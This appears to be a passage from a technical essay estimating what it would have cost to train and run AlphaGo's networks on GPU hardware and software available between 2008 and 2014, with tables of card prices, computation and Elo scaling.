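Some institutions already had thousands of these cards. Tianhe-1A, at China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, became the world's fastest computer in November 2010. *GPU Supercomputing Arrives on Amazon's Cloud* (Hemsoth, 2010) lists 7,168 M2050s and 14,336 Xeon processors in it. Press reports at the time put its price at about $88 million. Three of the four fastest supercomputers that month used GPUs, according to insideHPC's *Amazon Announces Cluster GPU Instance for Cloud Computing* (2010). The other two with GPUs were Nebulae in Shenzhen, with about 4,600 cards, and Tsubame 2.0 in Tokyo, with about 4,200.

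AlphaGo Fan's final run needed 54 cards, less than 1% of the GPUs in Tianhe-1A. The machine's price works out to $12,300 per GPU, including the processors, network and everything else. With that price written off over two years, the final run would have cost $55,000, less than on Amazon but far more than on gaming cards. A project that did not already have the training recipe would have taken 5% of the machine for three months.

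Machine learning researchers used almost none of this capacity. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to the seven systems that set records for training computation between 2009 and 2016. Counting final runs only, the trend rises from about 6×10¹⁶ FLOPs to 3×10¹⁸. At 30% utilisation, Tianhe-1A could have performed the computation at the start of the trend in 27 seconds. AlphaGo Fan's final run used about 1,450 times as much computation as that starting value.

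A team proposing AlphaGo in 2010 would have asked for over a thousand times more computation than anyone in the field had used, though the cost would have been ordinary for a research grant. The amount of computation may have been a larger obstacle than the price. A grant committee would have had little evidence that a network trained at that scale would learn anything useful, and good reason to doubt that a 13-layer network would train at all.

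### How to train thirteen layers

At each layer of a deep network, the backward pass multiplies the correction by the slope of the layer's activation function, the curve that turns each filter's sum into its output. A common choice before 2010 was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 0.25. After 12 such layers, the slopes alone shrink the correction by a factor of at least 4¹², or about 17 million, so the first layers barely learn. Larger weights can offset some of this shrinkage, but they push the sums towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero.

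The rectified linear unit avoids the problem. It outputs its sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is either 1 or 0. When a correction passes through an active unit, the unit itself doesn't shrink it. Nair and Hinton (2010) showed that rectifiers improve restricted Boltzmann machines, the kind of network that Raina and colleagues had trained at Stanford a year earlier. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) then trained deep rectifier networks directly, without the usual preliminary stage in which each layer learned on its own from unlabelled data. AlphaGo's policy network uses rectifiers in all 12 of its hidden layers.

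Starting weights matter too, because poor ones weaken the signal passing through a layer. Suppose each filter adds up n inputs, with random starting weights of standard deviation σ. If half of the units below output zero, each layer multiplies the typical size of the signal by √(nσ²/2). A middle layer of AlphaGo has 1,728 inputs per filter, so with σ = 0.01, a common choice at the time, the factor is 0.29. After 11 layers, the signal has shrunk by a factor of about 700,000.

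Glorot and Bengio (2010) gave a rule for choosing σ from the number of inputs and outputs, so that neither the signal nor the correction shrinks. For AlphaGo's middle layers it gives σ = 0.024. The rule did not allow for the zeros that rectifiers produce, so in a network that uses them the signal still falls by a factor of 45 over 11 layers. A version for rectifiers, which raises σ to 0.034, appeared only in 2015. The 2010 rule was probably good enough, though, because Simonyan and Zisserman reported that their VGG networks, which had up to 19 layers, trained with it. Silver and colleagues don't say how DeepMind set AlphaGo's starting weights.

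Neither fix needed faster hardware. A rectifier takes less computation than a sigmoid, and the rule for setting the starting weights is one line of code. A team with a GTX 280 in 2008 could have used both if it had known about them.

The rest of AlphaGo's training method was older still. DeepMind used plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error on the current minibatch. The step size started at 0.003 and halved every 80 million steps. DeepMind did not use momentum, an old refinement that carries part of each step into the next.

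AlphaGo's training didn't depend on dropout either, a technique from 2012 that discourages memorisation by switching off random units during training. Silver and colleagues don't mention it. Their 192-filter network predicted 58.0% of the moves it had trained on and 55.4% of new ones, a small gap that suggests it memorised little. A team in 2010 with fewer games to train on might have seen a larger gap.

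Fast cards could partly make up for missing training techniques. Ciresan and colleagues (2010) trained fully connected networks with up to five hidden layers and 12 million weights to recognise handwritten digits. They used GTX 280s, ordinary gradient descent and distorted copies of the training images, without rectifiers or a preliminary training stage. Their best network misread 0.35% of the test digits, the lowest error rate reported at the time. AlphaGo's networks had twelve hidden layers, far more than five, so this result doesn't establish that the same approach would have worked for them.

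In 2011 the same group described GPU code for convolutional networks that ran 10 to 60 times faster than their version for ordinary processors. Other groups could now read how to train a convolutional network on Fermi cards, though each still wrote its own code.

### AlexNet

The most influential demonstration was AlexNet, a network with eight layers and 60 million weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), at the University of Toronto, trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's top five predictions omitted the correct category for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

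Krizhevsky and colleagues needed two GTX 580s because their network didn't fit in the 3 GB of memory on one. They put half of the filters on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. This memory limit didn't apply to Go, where the policy network needs about 140 MB in training.

In the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues also compared two similar four-layer networks on small photographs, one with rectifiers and one with the tanh function, another S-shaped curve. The network with rectifiers reached a training error of 25% six times faster. If AlphaGo's two largest learning stages had also taken six times as long without rectifiers, the final run would have needed 3.8×10²⁰ FLOPs and the rent in 2010 would have risen from $82,000 to $360,000. A test on small networks is weak evidence for a 13-layer one, which might not have trained at all without rectifiers. But even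 with a sixfold slowdown in those stages, a well-funded team could have afforded the project.

AlexNet's training used about 5×10¹⁷ FLOPs, 1/185 of AlphaGo Fan's final run. On the two cards used for AlexNet, that run would have taken nearly three years. Finishing sooner would have required spreading the training over dozens of cards, which Krizhevsky and colleagues had not tried.

When Vinod Nair and Ilya Sutskever published their 2008 paper on predicting Go moves, they had the right kind of network for Go but not yet the methods to make it deep. Nair then published the work on rectifiers with Hinton, and Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper and later helped train AlphaGo's networks.

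### DistBelief

DeepMind spread AlphaGo's training over 50 GPUs with DistBelief, a system that Google had built for CPUs. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes training networks with billions of weights on tens of thousands of CPU cores, in clusters of thousands of computers. DistBelief can split a single network across several machines, and it can also run many copies of the network at once on different examples.

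The copies work together through a parameter server, a group of machines that stores the current weights. In the method that Dean and colleagues call Downpour SGD, each copy repeats a short cycle:

1. It fetches the latest weights from the server.
2. It calculates a correction from its own minibatch.
3. It sends the correction back, and the server applies it immediately.

No copy waits for another, so a slow or broken machine doesn't hold up the rest. But a copy often calculates its correction from weights that other copies have since changed, which is why DeepMind set its limit of 100 steps.

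DistBelief as published could not have trained AlphaGo the way DeepMind did. It did not support training across several GPUs, according to *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a blog commentary on the 2012 paper. Google must have added multi-GPU training later, since AlphaGo's training used it.

Google's CPU clusters alone could have supplied the arithmetic. Each CPU core in Amazon's GPU machines peaked at about 23 billion FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, 10,000 such cores would perform AlphaGo Fan's 8.7×10¹⁹ operations in two weeks. But if each eight-core machine ran its own copy of the network, there would be 1,250 copies, and nearly every correction would be older than DeepMind's limit allowed. Self-play games don't have this problem, so a company could have played all 30 million on idle CPUs.

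A team outside Google would have had to write its own parameter server, but it could have been much simpler than DistBelief. DistBelief was complex mostly because it split networks too large for one machine, and AlphaGo's weights take up only 16 MB. The server would only need to keep the weights in memory, send them on request, number each correction and discard outdated corrections. With 54 rented M2050s, each finishing about 2.3 minibatches a second, it would receive nearly 2 GB of corrections every second and send out as much in new weights. A 10-gigabit connection carries 1.25 GB/s each way, so the weights would have to be divided between at least two machines, which would cost very little to rent.

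Teams that bought gaming cards had a harder networking problem than in 2008. A machine with four GTX 580s would produce about 220 MB of corrections a second, well beyond what gigabit Ethernet carries. A team would have had to buy a faster network or combine the four cards' corrections before sending them.

The team could also have avoided distributed training almost entirely. Only the two stages that learn from stored positions, which total about 5.9×10¹⁹ FLOPs, need cards that constantly share weights. One computer with four GTX 580s, costing about $3,700, could have finished them in roughly a year at 30% utilisation, with the weights passing between cards inside the machine. With 128 filters instead of 192, the two stages would have taken less than six months.

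## Mature libraries and the first strong Go networks, 2013 to 2014

By the end of 2014, twelve $549 graphics cards could have completed AlphaGo Fan's final run in two months. The cards, host computers and a network to connect them would have cost about $14,000. Free software had replaced much of the code that earlier teams wrote by hand, and two groups had trained deep networks that played Go fairly well without search. One group trained its network in four days on a single gaming card.

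### The cards

| Card | On sale | Peak (FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce GTX Titan | February 2013 | 4.50 trillion | 6 GB | 288 GB/s | $999 |
| GeForce GTX 780 | May 2013 | 3.98 trillion | 3 GB | 288 GB/s | $649 |
| Tesla K40 | November 2013 | 4.29 trillion | 12 GB | 288 GB/s | about $5,500 |
| GeForce GTX Titan Black | February 2014 | 5.12 trillion | 6 GB | 336 GB/s | $999 |
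| GeForce GTX 980 | September 2014 | 4.95 trillion | 4 GB | 224 GB/s | $549 |

The K40 cost more than five times as much as the Titan and was slightly slower at 32-bit precision. Its 12 GB of memory helped people who trained image networks but was far more than a Go network needs.

Renting also became cheaper. In November 2013 Amazon introduced its G2 machine, which had one Nvidia GRID K520 processor with a peak of 2.46 trillion FLOP/s and cost $0.65 an hour. A dollar bought nearly four times as much peak speed as on Amazon's 2010 machines.

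### Stanford's 16 servers

Writing fast code for neural networks still took experts a lot of work in 2013. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) described a Stanford cluster built from commodity off-the-shelf (COTS) parts. It had 16 servers, each with four GTX 680s, connected by a fast InfiniBand network.

Their first program for the main calculation ran at 300 billion FLOP/s on a GTX 680, a tenth of the card's peak. They then changed the network so that blocks of neurons looked at the same patch of the image, which let them adapt a highly tuned matrix multiplication routine. With this change, the forward pass ran at 885 billion FLOP/s, the backward pass at 808 billion and the weight-correction calculation at 702 billion. If each accounts for a third of the operations, the average is about 790 billion FLOP/s, or 26% of peak.

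AlphaGo's price in 2012 depended on whether the GTX 680's limited memory bandwidth would slow it down. These timings show that it did so to some extent, since an overclocked GTX 580 with roughly half the peak speed was faster on all three calculations. But at 790 billion FLOP/s each, 22 GTX 680s could have completed AlphaGo Fan's final run in two months, for about $25,000. A Go network might have run more slowly, because its 3-by-3 filters are much smaller than the 20-by-20 patches in the Stanford network.

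Google had trained a network with more than a billion weights on 1,000 machines using DistBelief. Coates and colleagues trained one of similar size on three of their 16 servers in a couple of days. Using all 16, they trained a network with 11 billion weights in about three days. The extra size brought no benefit. The best face-detecting neuron in the 11-billion-weight network classified 86.5% of test images correctly, compared with 88.2% for the best one in a network with 1.8 billion weights.

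Coates and colleagues don't say what the cluster cost. The Register (2013) put it at around $20,000, citing *Wired*, and Google's equipment at around $1 million. SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb* gives the price of a GTX 680 at the time as more than $400, so the 64 cards in the 16 servers would have cost over $25,600 on their own. The $20,000 may be for the three-server version. With the same allowance for hosts and networking as before, three servers would cost about $14,000 and 16 would cost about $73,000, plus something for InfiniBand.

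That cluster could have trained AlphaGo. Its 64 cards, at 790 billion FLOP/s each, would perform 8.7×10¹⁹ operations in 20 days. Four cards training AlphaGo's policy network would produce about 370 MB of weight corrections a second, and each server's InfiniBand link could carry up to 7 GB a second. The Stanford software would have needed changes because it split one network across all the GPUs, which gave smaller networks little extra speed. Even the smallest network in the tests had 185 million weights, almost 50 times as many as AlphaGo's. A Go team would have given each card its own copy of the network, as DeepMind did.

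### What the libraries supplied

Coates and colleagues hoped someone would turn their routines into a library for other researchers. Several such libraries already existed or appeared within 18 months.

Torch7, a toolkit scripted in Lua, dates from 2011 and could train convolutional networks on GPUs. Caffe came from the University of California, Berkeley. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Caffe* that replicating a published network could take "months of work by a researcher or engineer". With Caffe, a researcher describes the network layer by layer in a text file, and the program reads examples from disk, runs the forward and backward passes, updates the weights, lowers the step size on a schedule and saves its progress so that training can resume after a crash. Every module comes with a test, which matters because a bug in a backward pass often makes a network learn badly without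 an error message.

Caffe could read about 150 MB of training data a second on ordinary machines. A Go position takes up 69 KB in its bulkiest form, so Caffe could read about 2,200 positions a second, enough to supply a dozen GTX 980s.

Nvidia's cuDNN, released in 2014, is a library one level below Caffe and Torch that provides fast routines for the calculations inside a network, mainly convolution. A team in 2008 could have turned a convolution into one large matrix multiplication, but with 3-by-3 filters this copies each value up to nine times, and the card uses memory bandwidth to write the copies and read them back. cuDNN builds the same matrix in small pieces in the chip's own fast memory, so the copies never reach the card's main memory.

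In *cuDNN*, Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) found that, on a K40, Caffe trained a standard image network 1.36 times as fast with the cuDNN library as without it. At Baidu, cuDNN was about 30% faster on average than the usual method of turning convolutions into matrix multiplications.

Their results for small minibatches matter more for Go, because DeepMind used minibatches of 16 examples to train AlphaGo's policy network. At that size, cuDNN kept 86% of its maximum speed. cuda-convnet2, a competing library by Alex Krizhevsky, did well with large minibatches but poorly with 64 examples or fewer.

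The layer in these tests that most resembles AlphaGo's layers has 3-by-3 filters on a 13-by-13 grid. It ran at 1.01 trillion FLOP/s on the K40 (24% of peak) and 1.87 trillion on the GTX 980 (38%). If the program had refetched every value from memory for each filter, the GTX 980's bandwidth would have limited it to about 1 trillion FLOP/s, so the library was clearly reusing data. After the 14% loss for minibatches of 16, the estimates for a Go network are about 20% of peak on the K40 and 32% on the GTX 980.

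The researchers' time saved was probably worth more than the speed. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of a researcher today at $330,000 a year. At that rate, three months of one person's work costs about $80,000, several times the price of the cards for AlphaGo Fan's final run.

A Go team would still have had to write a program that implements the rules and prepares the input planes, the self-play training code, and the server that shares weights between machines. Chetlur and colleagues listed support for multiple GPUs as future work.

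### Four days on one GTX 780

Two papers in December 2014 showed what deep networks could do in Go. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh trained a network with seven convolutional layers of 32 to 64 filters and one fully connected layer. It predicted 44.4% of moves in strong players' games on the KGS server and 41.1% in a collection of professional games.

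The network needs about 320 million FLOPs for a forward pass, a ninth of what AlphaGo's policy network needs. Training went through 14.7 million positions ten times, which takes 1.4×10¹⁷ FLOPs including the backward passes. This took roughly four days on one GTX 780, so the card averaged 0.4 trillion FLOP/s, or 10% of its peak. DeepMind's cards had about the same utilisation a year later, even though they had to wait for each other and a single card does not.

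Clark and Storkey wrote that they were "limited primarily by running time", and that making the network deeper or wider almost always improved it. They wanted to train on all eight rotations and reflections of each position, but that would have taken almost a month, so they forced the filters to be symmetric, which cut the number of weights to about an eighth. In a smaller test network, removing the symmetry lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 35.0%. The month of computation they avoided would have cost about $800 on Amazon's machines, at the same utilisation.

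Without search, the network won about 86% of its games against GNU Go, a program that doesn't use Monte Carlo tree search. It won 12% to 14% against Fuego, which does, when Fuego had ten seconds a move. The network's strength was estimated at about 4 to 5 kyu, a level that takes most people years of study.

### Twelve layers at DeepMind

Maddison and colleagues, all four of whom later co-wrote the AlphaGo paper, trained a 12-layer network that predicted 55% of expert moves. Each layer had 128 filters, and the network had 2.3 million weights in total. A forward pass takes 1.26 billion FLOPs.

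"Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" describes a network trained on 50 GPUs at once, using the method from the DistBelief paper, and then refined on one GPU for three more passes through the data. It doesn't give the GPU model or the training time. It says that each of the 50 copies trained for 25 passes through 27.4 million positions, which is ambiguous. If the copies shared the 25 passes, the whole run took 2.9×10¹⁸ FLOPs. If each copy made 25 passes, it took 1.3×10²⁰, more than AlphaGo Fan's entire final run.

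The smaller figure is much more likely. AlphaGo's policy network was trained on each position about 190 times, counting all its orientations, and scored 2.6 percentage points higher on positions it had trained on than on new ones. A 10-layer network in the 2014 paper had a gap of only about half a point. More than a thousand passes would have produced a larger gap.

Maddison and colleagues timed their network on a Titan Black, which evaluated 128 positions in 0.15 seconds. That is 1.07 trillion FLOP/s, or 21% of the card's peak. If their training cards ran at 50% to 100% of that speed, the run took about 31 to 63 GPU-days. The 50 cards would have finished their part in about a day, and the refinement on one GPU would have taken another three to seven days. One GTX 980 running at 30% of its peak could have done the whole run in 23 days.

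| | Clark and Storkey | Maddison and colleagues | AlphaGo's policy network, human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Filters per layer | 32 to 64 | 128 | 192 |
| Positions processed | 147 million | 770 million | 5.4 billion |
| Training computation (FLOPs) | 1.4×10¹⁷ | 2.9×10¹⁸ | 4.6×10¹⁹ |
| Hardware | 1 GTX 780 for 4 days | 50 GPUs, then 1, for perhaps 4 to 8 days | 50 GPUs for 3 weeks |
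| Rent on G2 machines at 20% utilisation | $50 | $1,100 | $17,000 |
| Expert moves predicted | 44.4% | 55.2% | 55.4% |

The 12-layer network beat GNU Go in 97% of games. Against the tree-search program Pachi, it won 47% of games when Pachi used 10,000 rollouts a move, but only 11% when Pachi used 100,000. It won 46% against MoGo and 13% against Fuego, two other tree-search programs, at 100,000 rollouts a move. Aja Huang, a 6-dan amateur on the team, predicted 52% of the expert moves on randomly chosen positions from the test set, give or take about 6 percentage points.

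The methods were simple enough for an earlier team to use. Training used no momentum, and the starting weights were random numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. By the rule for rectifier networks, weights of that size shrink the signal by a factor of about 57 over 11 layers, slightly more than the factor of 45 for AlphaGo's layers under the 2010 rule. The network still trained.

Both papers also give some evidence of how much computation went into experiments. Clark and Storkey trained eight variants of a medium-sized network for about a day each, which in total took as much GPU time as their two full-size networks. If the networks at the four main depths that Maddison and colleagues compared all trained for the same number of passes, together they needed about 2.6 times as much computation as the 12-layer network alone. These are lower limits because they leave out unpublished attempts.

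### What sixteen times the computation bought

AlphaGo's training on human games used 16 times as much computation as the 12-layer network, and its accuracy was 0.2 points higher.

| Network | Training computation (FLOPs) | Expert moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues, 3 layers of 128 filters | 0.7×10¹⁸ | 48.0% |
| 6 layers | 1.4×10¹⁸ | 51.2% |
| 10 layers | 2.4×10¹⁸ | 54.5% |
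| 12 layers | 2.9×10¹⁸ | 55.2% |
| AlphaGo, 13 layers of 128 filters | 2.1×10¹⁹ | 54.6% |
| AlphaGo, 192 filters | 4.6×10¹⁹ | 55.4% |
| AlphaGo, 256 filters | 8.0×10¹⁹ | 55.9% |

Going from 3 layers to 12 raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points and took about four times the computation. Training AlphaGo's match version took 4.3×10¹⁹ more FLOPs than training the 12-layer network, a difference equal to half of AlphaGo Fan's final run, but the match version was barely more accurate. Their accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because the teams held back different positions for testing and the 2014 network also received the player's rank as an input, which probably made prediction easier. Among DeepMind's three networks, which had the same test, almost four times as much computation raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

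However, accuracy is an imperfect guide to playing strength. In a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, AlphaGo's policy network without search won 55% of its games against Pachi at 400,000 simulations a move. The 12-layer network won 11% against a weaker Pachi at 100,000. Some of that difference may come from AlphaGo's longer training, wider layers and inputs, which marked moves that would put the player's own stones in danger of capture or fill in their eyes, the enclosed points that keep a group alive. In DeepMind's tests, giving the network 20 input planes instead of 12 left its accuracy at 54.7% but raised its wins against the match version from 30% to 38%.

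A team short of money in 2014 could therefore have trained on human games for a sixteenth as long and gone straight to self-play. That would have cut the final run from 8.7×10¹⁹ to about 4.4×10¹⁹ FLOPs. Nobody has published a test of whether self-play would have made up the difference in strength.

### The price in 2014

By this time, utilisation mattered more than the choice of gaming card. Coates and colleagues' first program, Clark and Storkey's network and AlphaGo all ran at about 10% of peak speed, while tuned code reached 20% to 40%. The table uses 30% for the GTX 980 and 20% for Amazon's K520, which is from the same generation as the K40. The purchase prices include host computers and a network.

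| Computation | GTX 980s needed at 30% | Cost to buy | Cost to buy at 10% | Rent on G2 machines at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, final run in two months | 12 | $14,000 | $41,000 | $32,000 |
| AlphaGo Fan, project with the recipe, four months | 12 | $14,000 | $41,000 | $64,000 |
| AlphaGo Fan, project without the recipe, four months | 57 | $68,000 | $200,000 | $320,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee, low estimate, five months | 26 | $31,000 | $93,000 | $180,000 |
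| AlphaGo Lee, central estimate | 104 | $125,000 | $370,000 | $730,000 |
| AlphaGo Lee, high estimate | 520 | $620,000 | $1.9 million | $3.7 million |

AlphaGo Fan's final run would have cost about $1,300, including electricity and with the twelve cards written off over two years. Scaling DeepMind's reported GPU time to a GTX 980 gives 610 to 1,920 GPU-days, and the operation count gives 680 to 2,030, so both methods lead to nearly the same price.

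These prices apply only to the last months of 2014, after the GTX 980 and cuDNN came out. A team that bought GTX Titans in early 2013 would have spent $33,000 on 19 cards for the final run at 20% utilisation, or $67,000 at 10%. K40s would have cost about $146,000 at 20% and been no faster.

Twelve cards fit in three computers, but each computer would have produced nearly 700 MB of corrections a second, three times as much as one with four GTX 580s. The team would therefore have needed a fast network between the computers. It could instead have run the two stages that learn from stored positions on a single four-card computer in just under four months, and used any other cards for self-play. Those stages would have taken about a year on GTX 580s.

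The AlphaGo Lee rows cover only the final run. If a team that had to find the method itself needed ten times the central estimate, its cards would have cost about $1.25 million at 30% utilisation or $3.7 million at 10%. A well-funded team could have afforded either.

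## Playing the match on hardware from before 2015

After training AlphaGo's networks, a team would also have had to pay for a machine to run them in a match. Training can run slowly for months, but each player in a match has limited time, so slower hardware makes the program play worse.

Silver and colleagues describe two versions of AlphaGo Fan, a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and the cluster that played Fan Hui, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. In the cluster, one master machine kept the whole search tree and sent positions to the other CPUs for rollouts and to the GPUs for evaluation by the networks. A "CPU" in these counts is almost certainly a processor core or thread, because no ordinary computer holds 48 processor chips. This affects the price, since about 300 quad-core processors provide 1,202 cores.

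### What played Lee Sedol

Press reports during the Lee Sedol match misreported AlphaGo's hardware. The Economist's *Showdown* (2016) reported 1,920 processor chips and 280 graphics chips. Those numbers match the largest configuration DeepMind had tested for its AlphaGo Fan paper, published two months earlier. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gave 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, the hardware AlphaGo used against Fan Hui.

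In May 2016, two months after the match, Jouppi (2016) revealed in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* that AlphaGo had played Lee on TPUs, Google's own chips. The following year, Silver and colleagues reported in the AlphaGo Zero paper that AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 TPUs "rather than GPUs", distributed over many machines. They don't say how many CPUs it used for rollouts.

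### What each extra GPU was worth

DeepMind tested AlphaGo Fan on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds of thinking time per move. The last two columns below come from the Elo formula, using Fan Hui's rating of 2,908.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo rating | Expected score against Fan Hui | Chance of winning a five-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | 1.5% | almost none |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 27% | 13% |
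| 4 | 48 | 2,850 | 42% | 35% |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 47% | 45% |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 | 54% | 58% |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 | 73% | 87% |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 79% | 94% |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 82% | 95% |

The second GPU added 557 Elo points, while going from 8 GPUs to 176 added only 250. The ratings are approximate. They imply that the two-GPU version would win 29% of its games against the eight-GPU version, but it won 41% (95% confidence interval 26% to 58%).

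### Slower cards as fewer cards

The table is also a rough guide to older hardware. Eight GPUs that take four times as long per position do the work of two of DeepMind's, so they would play at a rating of about 2,738 and win about one game in four against Fan Hui. A GTX 580 from 2010 running at 10% of its peak would be about this slow, taking 17.7 milliseconds for an evaluation that took DeepMind 4.8.

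This works because AlphaGo adapts its search to the speed of its GPUs. A position goes to the policy network only after the search has visited it more than about 40 times, and AlphaGo adjusts that threshold so that positions join the queue about as fast as the GPUs can evaluate them. Until the network's result arrives, a much simpler policy, based on stone patterns like the one for rollouts, suggests the moves. With slow cards the search relies on this substitute for longer. DeepMind tested a version that used the substitute in place of the policy network throughout, and its rating was 2,077, about as low as the full program's on a single GPU.

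But eight slow cards are not quite as good as two fast ones, because each evaluation takes longer. Both sets complete about 830 evaluations in two seconds, but each fast card completes about 417 in sequence and each slow card only 104. With slow cards, the search therefore has to choose more positions before the results of earlier ones are available.

DeepMind's tests of the policy network suggest that the penalty could be large. The 256-filter network took 7.1 milliseconds per evaluation and won 55% of its games inside AlphaGo's search against the match version. When DeepMind averaged its answers over several rotations and reflections of the board, the network became slightly more accurate but slower:

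| Time per evaluation | Games won inside AlphaGo's search | Elo change from the 7.1 ms version |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 ms | 55% | 0 |
| 13.9 ms | 38% | −120 |
| 27.6 ms | 14% | −350 |
| 55.3 ms | 5% | −550 |

Making the policy network about four times slower lowered AlphaGo's rating by roughly 350 points, more than twice the 152 points lost by going from eight GPUs to two. The two tests aren't equivalent, because the first slowed only the policy network, which used two of the eight GPUs in DeepMind's standard setup. Still, the two-GPU rating of 2,738 may be 200 points too high as an estimate for eight cards at a quarter of the speed.

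Older processors would also have played fewer rollouts per second. DeepMind's played about 1,000 a second per thread from an empty board, and there is no comparable measurement for AlphaGo's rollouts on a processor from 2008. AlphaGo was about 700 points weaker without rollouts. The two-GPU row in the table assumes 48 CPUs as fast as DeepMind's, so a team with older processors would have needed more than 48.

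### What a longer clock changes

In Fan Hui's formal games, each player had an hour, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. A player can take up to 30 seconds for every overtime move without losing a period. If AlphaGo played 120 moves in a game, it had at least 30 seconds for each, 15 times as long as in the scaling test. It also kept searching while Fan Hui was thinking.

Delayed evaluations matter less with 30 seconds to search. In that time, a card a quarter as fast as DeepMind's could complete more than 1,500 evaluations one after another, nearly four times as many as DeepMind's cards did in the two-second test.

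More time per move can also make up for less hardware. At 30 seconds a move, the single machine has 240 GPU-seconds and 1,440 CPU-seconds per move. The 112-GPU cluster had 224 and 1,528 in the two-second test, where it was rated 3,079. If playing strength depended only on the total amount of searching, the single machine would have won about 73% of its games against Fan Hui at match speed. It might have done slightly better than the cluster, since parallel searches waste some work.

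There are reasons to doubt this estimate. Silver and colleagues list the same ratings for a tournament at five seconds a move as for the test at two seconds, so their figures don't show how much extra time helps. Most of the ratings come from games between programs, and gains against other programs may not carry over fully to people. Fan Hui also beat the 176-GPU version in two of the five informal games, which allowed only the 30-second periods. Five games are too few to settle the matter, but a team that wanted to be confident of winning would have had reason to use more than one machine.

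### The price of a match machine

The table below shows what copies of both machines would have cost with each year's gaming cards. Each copy has enough cards to match the evaluations per second of DeepMind's GPUs. The lower figure in each range assumes a card reaches 30% of its peak, and the higher assumes 10%. Prices include quad-core host computers at $1,700 each and 23% for the network, as for the training machines. Each core counts as one of DeepMind's CPUs.

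| Year and card | Cards, copy of the single machine | Cost to buy | Cards, copy of the cluster | Cost to buy | Cost to buy cards for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, GTX 280 | 25–75 | $45,000–$100,000 | 550–1,650 | $1.1–2.2 million | $120,000–$360,000 |
| 2010, GTX 580 | 10–30 | $31,000–$44,000 | 217–650 | $760,000–$1.0 million | $41,000–$121,000 |
| 2012, GTX 680 | 5–15 | $28,000–$34,000 | 111–332 | $700,000–$830,000 | $21,000–$62,000 |
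| 2014, GTX 980 | 3–9 | $27,000–$31,000 | 69–207 | $680,000–$770,000 | $14,000–$41,000 |

The higher end of each range is more likely in a match than in training, because AlphaGo sends positions to its GPUs one at a time during play. Jouppi, Young and colleagues measured a similar loss of speed in Google's data centres in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). When one network had to answer within 7 milliseconds, an Nvidia K80 chip reached only 37% of its speed without a deadline. Unlike AlphaGo's networks, that network had no convolutional layers, so the loss for a Go network could be different.

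The cluster's price barely fell after 2010 because processors made up most of it. The 300 host computers cost about $630,000 with networking, and 69 GTX 980s would have added less than $50,000 in 2014. These figures are probably too high for the later years, since processors with more cores were available by then and a computer without four graphics cards needs a smaller power supply. If a core in 2008 played rollouts at half the speed of DeepMind's, the team would have needed twice as many cores, and the host computers alone would have cost nearly $1.3 million.

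A team could have used fewer cards by running the 128-filter policy network, which did as well in the search as the match version.

Renting changes the comparison because the team needs the machine only briefly. The first game against Lee lasted about three and a half hours, according to Business Insider, so five games that long would take less than 18 hours. A week's rental also leaves time for setup and testing. Amazon began renting out GPUs in November 2010. The figures for 2012 assume that rents fell in line with the long-run trend in price-performance.

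| Year and rented GPU | Copy of the single machine, one week | Copy of the cluster, one week | Final run, rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Tesla M2050 | $2,700–$8,000 | $59,000–$176,000 | $82,000–$246,000 |
| 2012, trend estimate | $1,500–$4,600 | $34,000–$101,000 | $47,000–$141,000 |
| 2014, GRID K520 | $700–$2,100 | $15,000–$46,000 | $21,000–$64,000 |

Amazon's default limit in 2010 was eight machines, with 16 GPUs and 64 processor cores in total. At 30% utilisation, they would have almost exactly matched AlphaGo's single machine, for $2,800 a week. Matching the cluster would have taken 166 machines, with 1,328 cores in total, which would have required Amazon's permission. If a team needed separate machines for rollouts, another 1,200 cores would have added about $40,000 a week at 2010 prices.

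### Which was the harder bill

For a team that rented its hardware, a week of the match cluster cost about 70% as much as the final training run. The ratio was the same in every year because faster GPUs make both jobs cheaper by the same factor. If the project included failed experiments, training cost much more than the cluster.

For a team that bought its hardware, copying the cluster would have cost six to nine times as much as the cards for the final run in 2008, and about 20 to 50 times as much in 2014. But the team would not have needed to buy the whole cluster, because the training cards could also play the match. The cards for a two-month final run, such as 90 GTX 280s in 2008 or twelve GTX 980s in 2014, would together evaluate about as many positions per second as 29 or 30 of DeepMind's GPUs, more than three times the number in the single machine.

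The training computers would have been short of processor cores instead. The 23 machines of 2008 had 92 cores, which would almost have matched the single machine's 48 even if each was only half as fast as DeepMind's. The three machines of 2014 had 12, and making up the difference would have cost about $19,000, more than the training cards and their hosts. So for a win over Fan Hui, training would have cost more than the match hardware in 2008 and about the same in 2014, unless the team wanted odds as good as the cluster's.

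### A machine for Lee Sedol

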